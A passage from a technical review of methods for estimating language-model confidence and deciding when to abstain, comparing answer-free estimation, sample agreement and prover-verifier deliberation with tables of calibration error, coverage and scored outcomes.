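A model tends to state more confidence in an answer when the conversation presents it as the model's own. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, which avoids this by asking for confidence before the model answers. One prompt shows the model ten questions and asks how many it could answer correctly, and a separate prompt asks for the answers. The method requires no training or labelled data.

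They tested it on multiple-choice physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. The table gives the ECE in percentage points, averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level.

| Model | Answer and confidence together | Answer ten questions, then estimate the number right | Estimate the number first, answer separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |
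| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because both ask for a count out of ten. Separating the estimate from the answers reduced the error for all three models, most of all for Claude 3 Sonnet. (The paper credits GPT-4o with a 58.4% reduction compared with the first column, but its own figures for the nine combinations show that this was Claude's. GPT-4o's was 43%.)

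The estimates were lower on easy and hard questions alike, which improves calibration on hard questions and worsens it on easy ones. On college biology, where Llama got 90% right, its ECE rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points. Models also gave higher estimates when the prompt told them to answer as an expert than as a layman, though their accuracy hardly changed.

The larger problem for a stop rule is that a count out of ten doesn't score individual answers. If a model predicts that it will get six of ten questions right, that number doesn't identify which four answers to withhold. The method could help decide whether to give a model a whole batch of questions, but the published tests don't show whether it can pick out individual errors.

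### Agreement and cross-examination

Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree also needs no labels. Semantic entropy measures their disagreement as −Σ s ln s, where s is the share of samples in each group of answers with the same meaning. If seven of ten answers are Canberra and three are Sydney, the entropy is 0.61. If all ten agree, it is 0, even if they are all wrong.

Errors that a model repeats in every sample are common enough to matter. Sedoc and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions eight times and took the majority answer, which was wrong on 33 questions. On 12 of those 33, all eight answers were the same.

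In prover-verifier deliberation, one model, the prover, must support its answer with three to five separate claims. A second model, the verifier, looks for flaws in the argument and can challenge the weakest claim before accepting or rejecting the argument.

With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, deliberation took about three model calls per question, fewer than drawing eight samples, but it was less reliable. Deliberation released 77% of the answers with a selective risk of 15.8%, while releasing an answer only when all eight samples agreed gave 72% coverage and a risk of 8.5%. Requiring the verifier to challenge at least once reduced deliberation's risk to 10.1%, but also reduced coverage to 65% and doubled the number of calls.

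The two methods catch different errors. The stricter verifier rejected 8 of the 12 wrong answers on which all the samples agreed, but it also rejected 27 right answers on which they agreed. Using it as a second check therefore withholds 35 answers to avoid 8 errors, which is worthwhile only if withholding an answer is less than 8/35, or about 0.23, times as bad as an error.

With a weak verifier, the released answers can be less accurate than the withheld ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same pair of Claude models released 31% of the answers, and 15.2% of those were right, compared with about 22% of those withheld. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku accepted claims it lacked the knowledge to question. They say the loss of the usual accuracy gap can serve as a warning without ground truth, but measuring that gap requires knowing which answers are right.

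Agreement may also transfer better than some learned scores. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted an agreement-based score on maths problems in some languages and tested it on problems in other languages. The score's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. A version of the method that relied on token probabilities did worse than those probabilities alone when it was fitted on one maths dataset and tested on another.

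### Ranking, calibration and points

Learned scores improved ranking on unfamiliar questions by similar amounts. AUROC rose by 0.14 both for the selector on NQ-Open and for the Brier reward over its starting model, and by 0.08 to 0.13 for *ConfTuner*. The final values, between 0.65 and 0.79, come from different models and questions, so they don't show which method is best.

Calibration on unfamiliar questions improved too, but never enough to trust a threshold of 0.9 without checking it. After *ConfTuner*, the average errors were 13 to 25 points. An error of 13 points can make a 0.8 chance of being right look like 0.93, which is above the 0.9 threshold for d = 0.1.

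A repair is worth using if it scores better than both always answering and always abstaining. Damani et al. and Li et al. don't report coverage and risk at fixed thresholds, so it is unknown whether their methods do. For GPQA Diamond, the points can be calculated from the counts that Sedoc et al. report.

| Rule for releasing Sonnet 4.6's answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Points at τ = 0.5 | Points at τ = 0.8 | Points at τ = 0.9 |
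| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always give the majority answer | 100% | 16.7% | 0.333 | 0.033 | −0.067 |
| All eight samples agree | 72% | 8.5% | 0.298 | 0.083 | 0.011 |
| Verifier accepts | 77% | 15.8% | 0.263 | 0.032 | −0.044 |
| Verifier accepts after a challenge | 65% | 10.1% | 0.260 | 0.065 | −0.001 |
| Samples agree and verifier accepts after a challenge | 54% | 3.7% | 0.250 | 0.088 | 0.034 |
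| Always abstain | 0% | Undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When an error loses as many points as a right answer gains (τ = 0.5), every confidence check scores worse than always answering. At τ = 0.8, using agreement more than doubles the score, and adding the verifier makes little difference. At τ = 0.9, only the two rules that use agreement score better than always abstaining. The combined rule released 107 answers, 4 of them wrong, so the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 8%, below the 10% that this threshold allows. It needs about 14 model calls per question.

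On harder questions, the best policy can be to answer nothing. In the strongest pairing that Sedoc and colleagues tried on Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.5 defended its answers against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system released 52% of the answers, and 59% of those were right. At τ = 0.8, it scored −0.11, compared with −0.34 for always answering and 0 for always abstaining.
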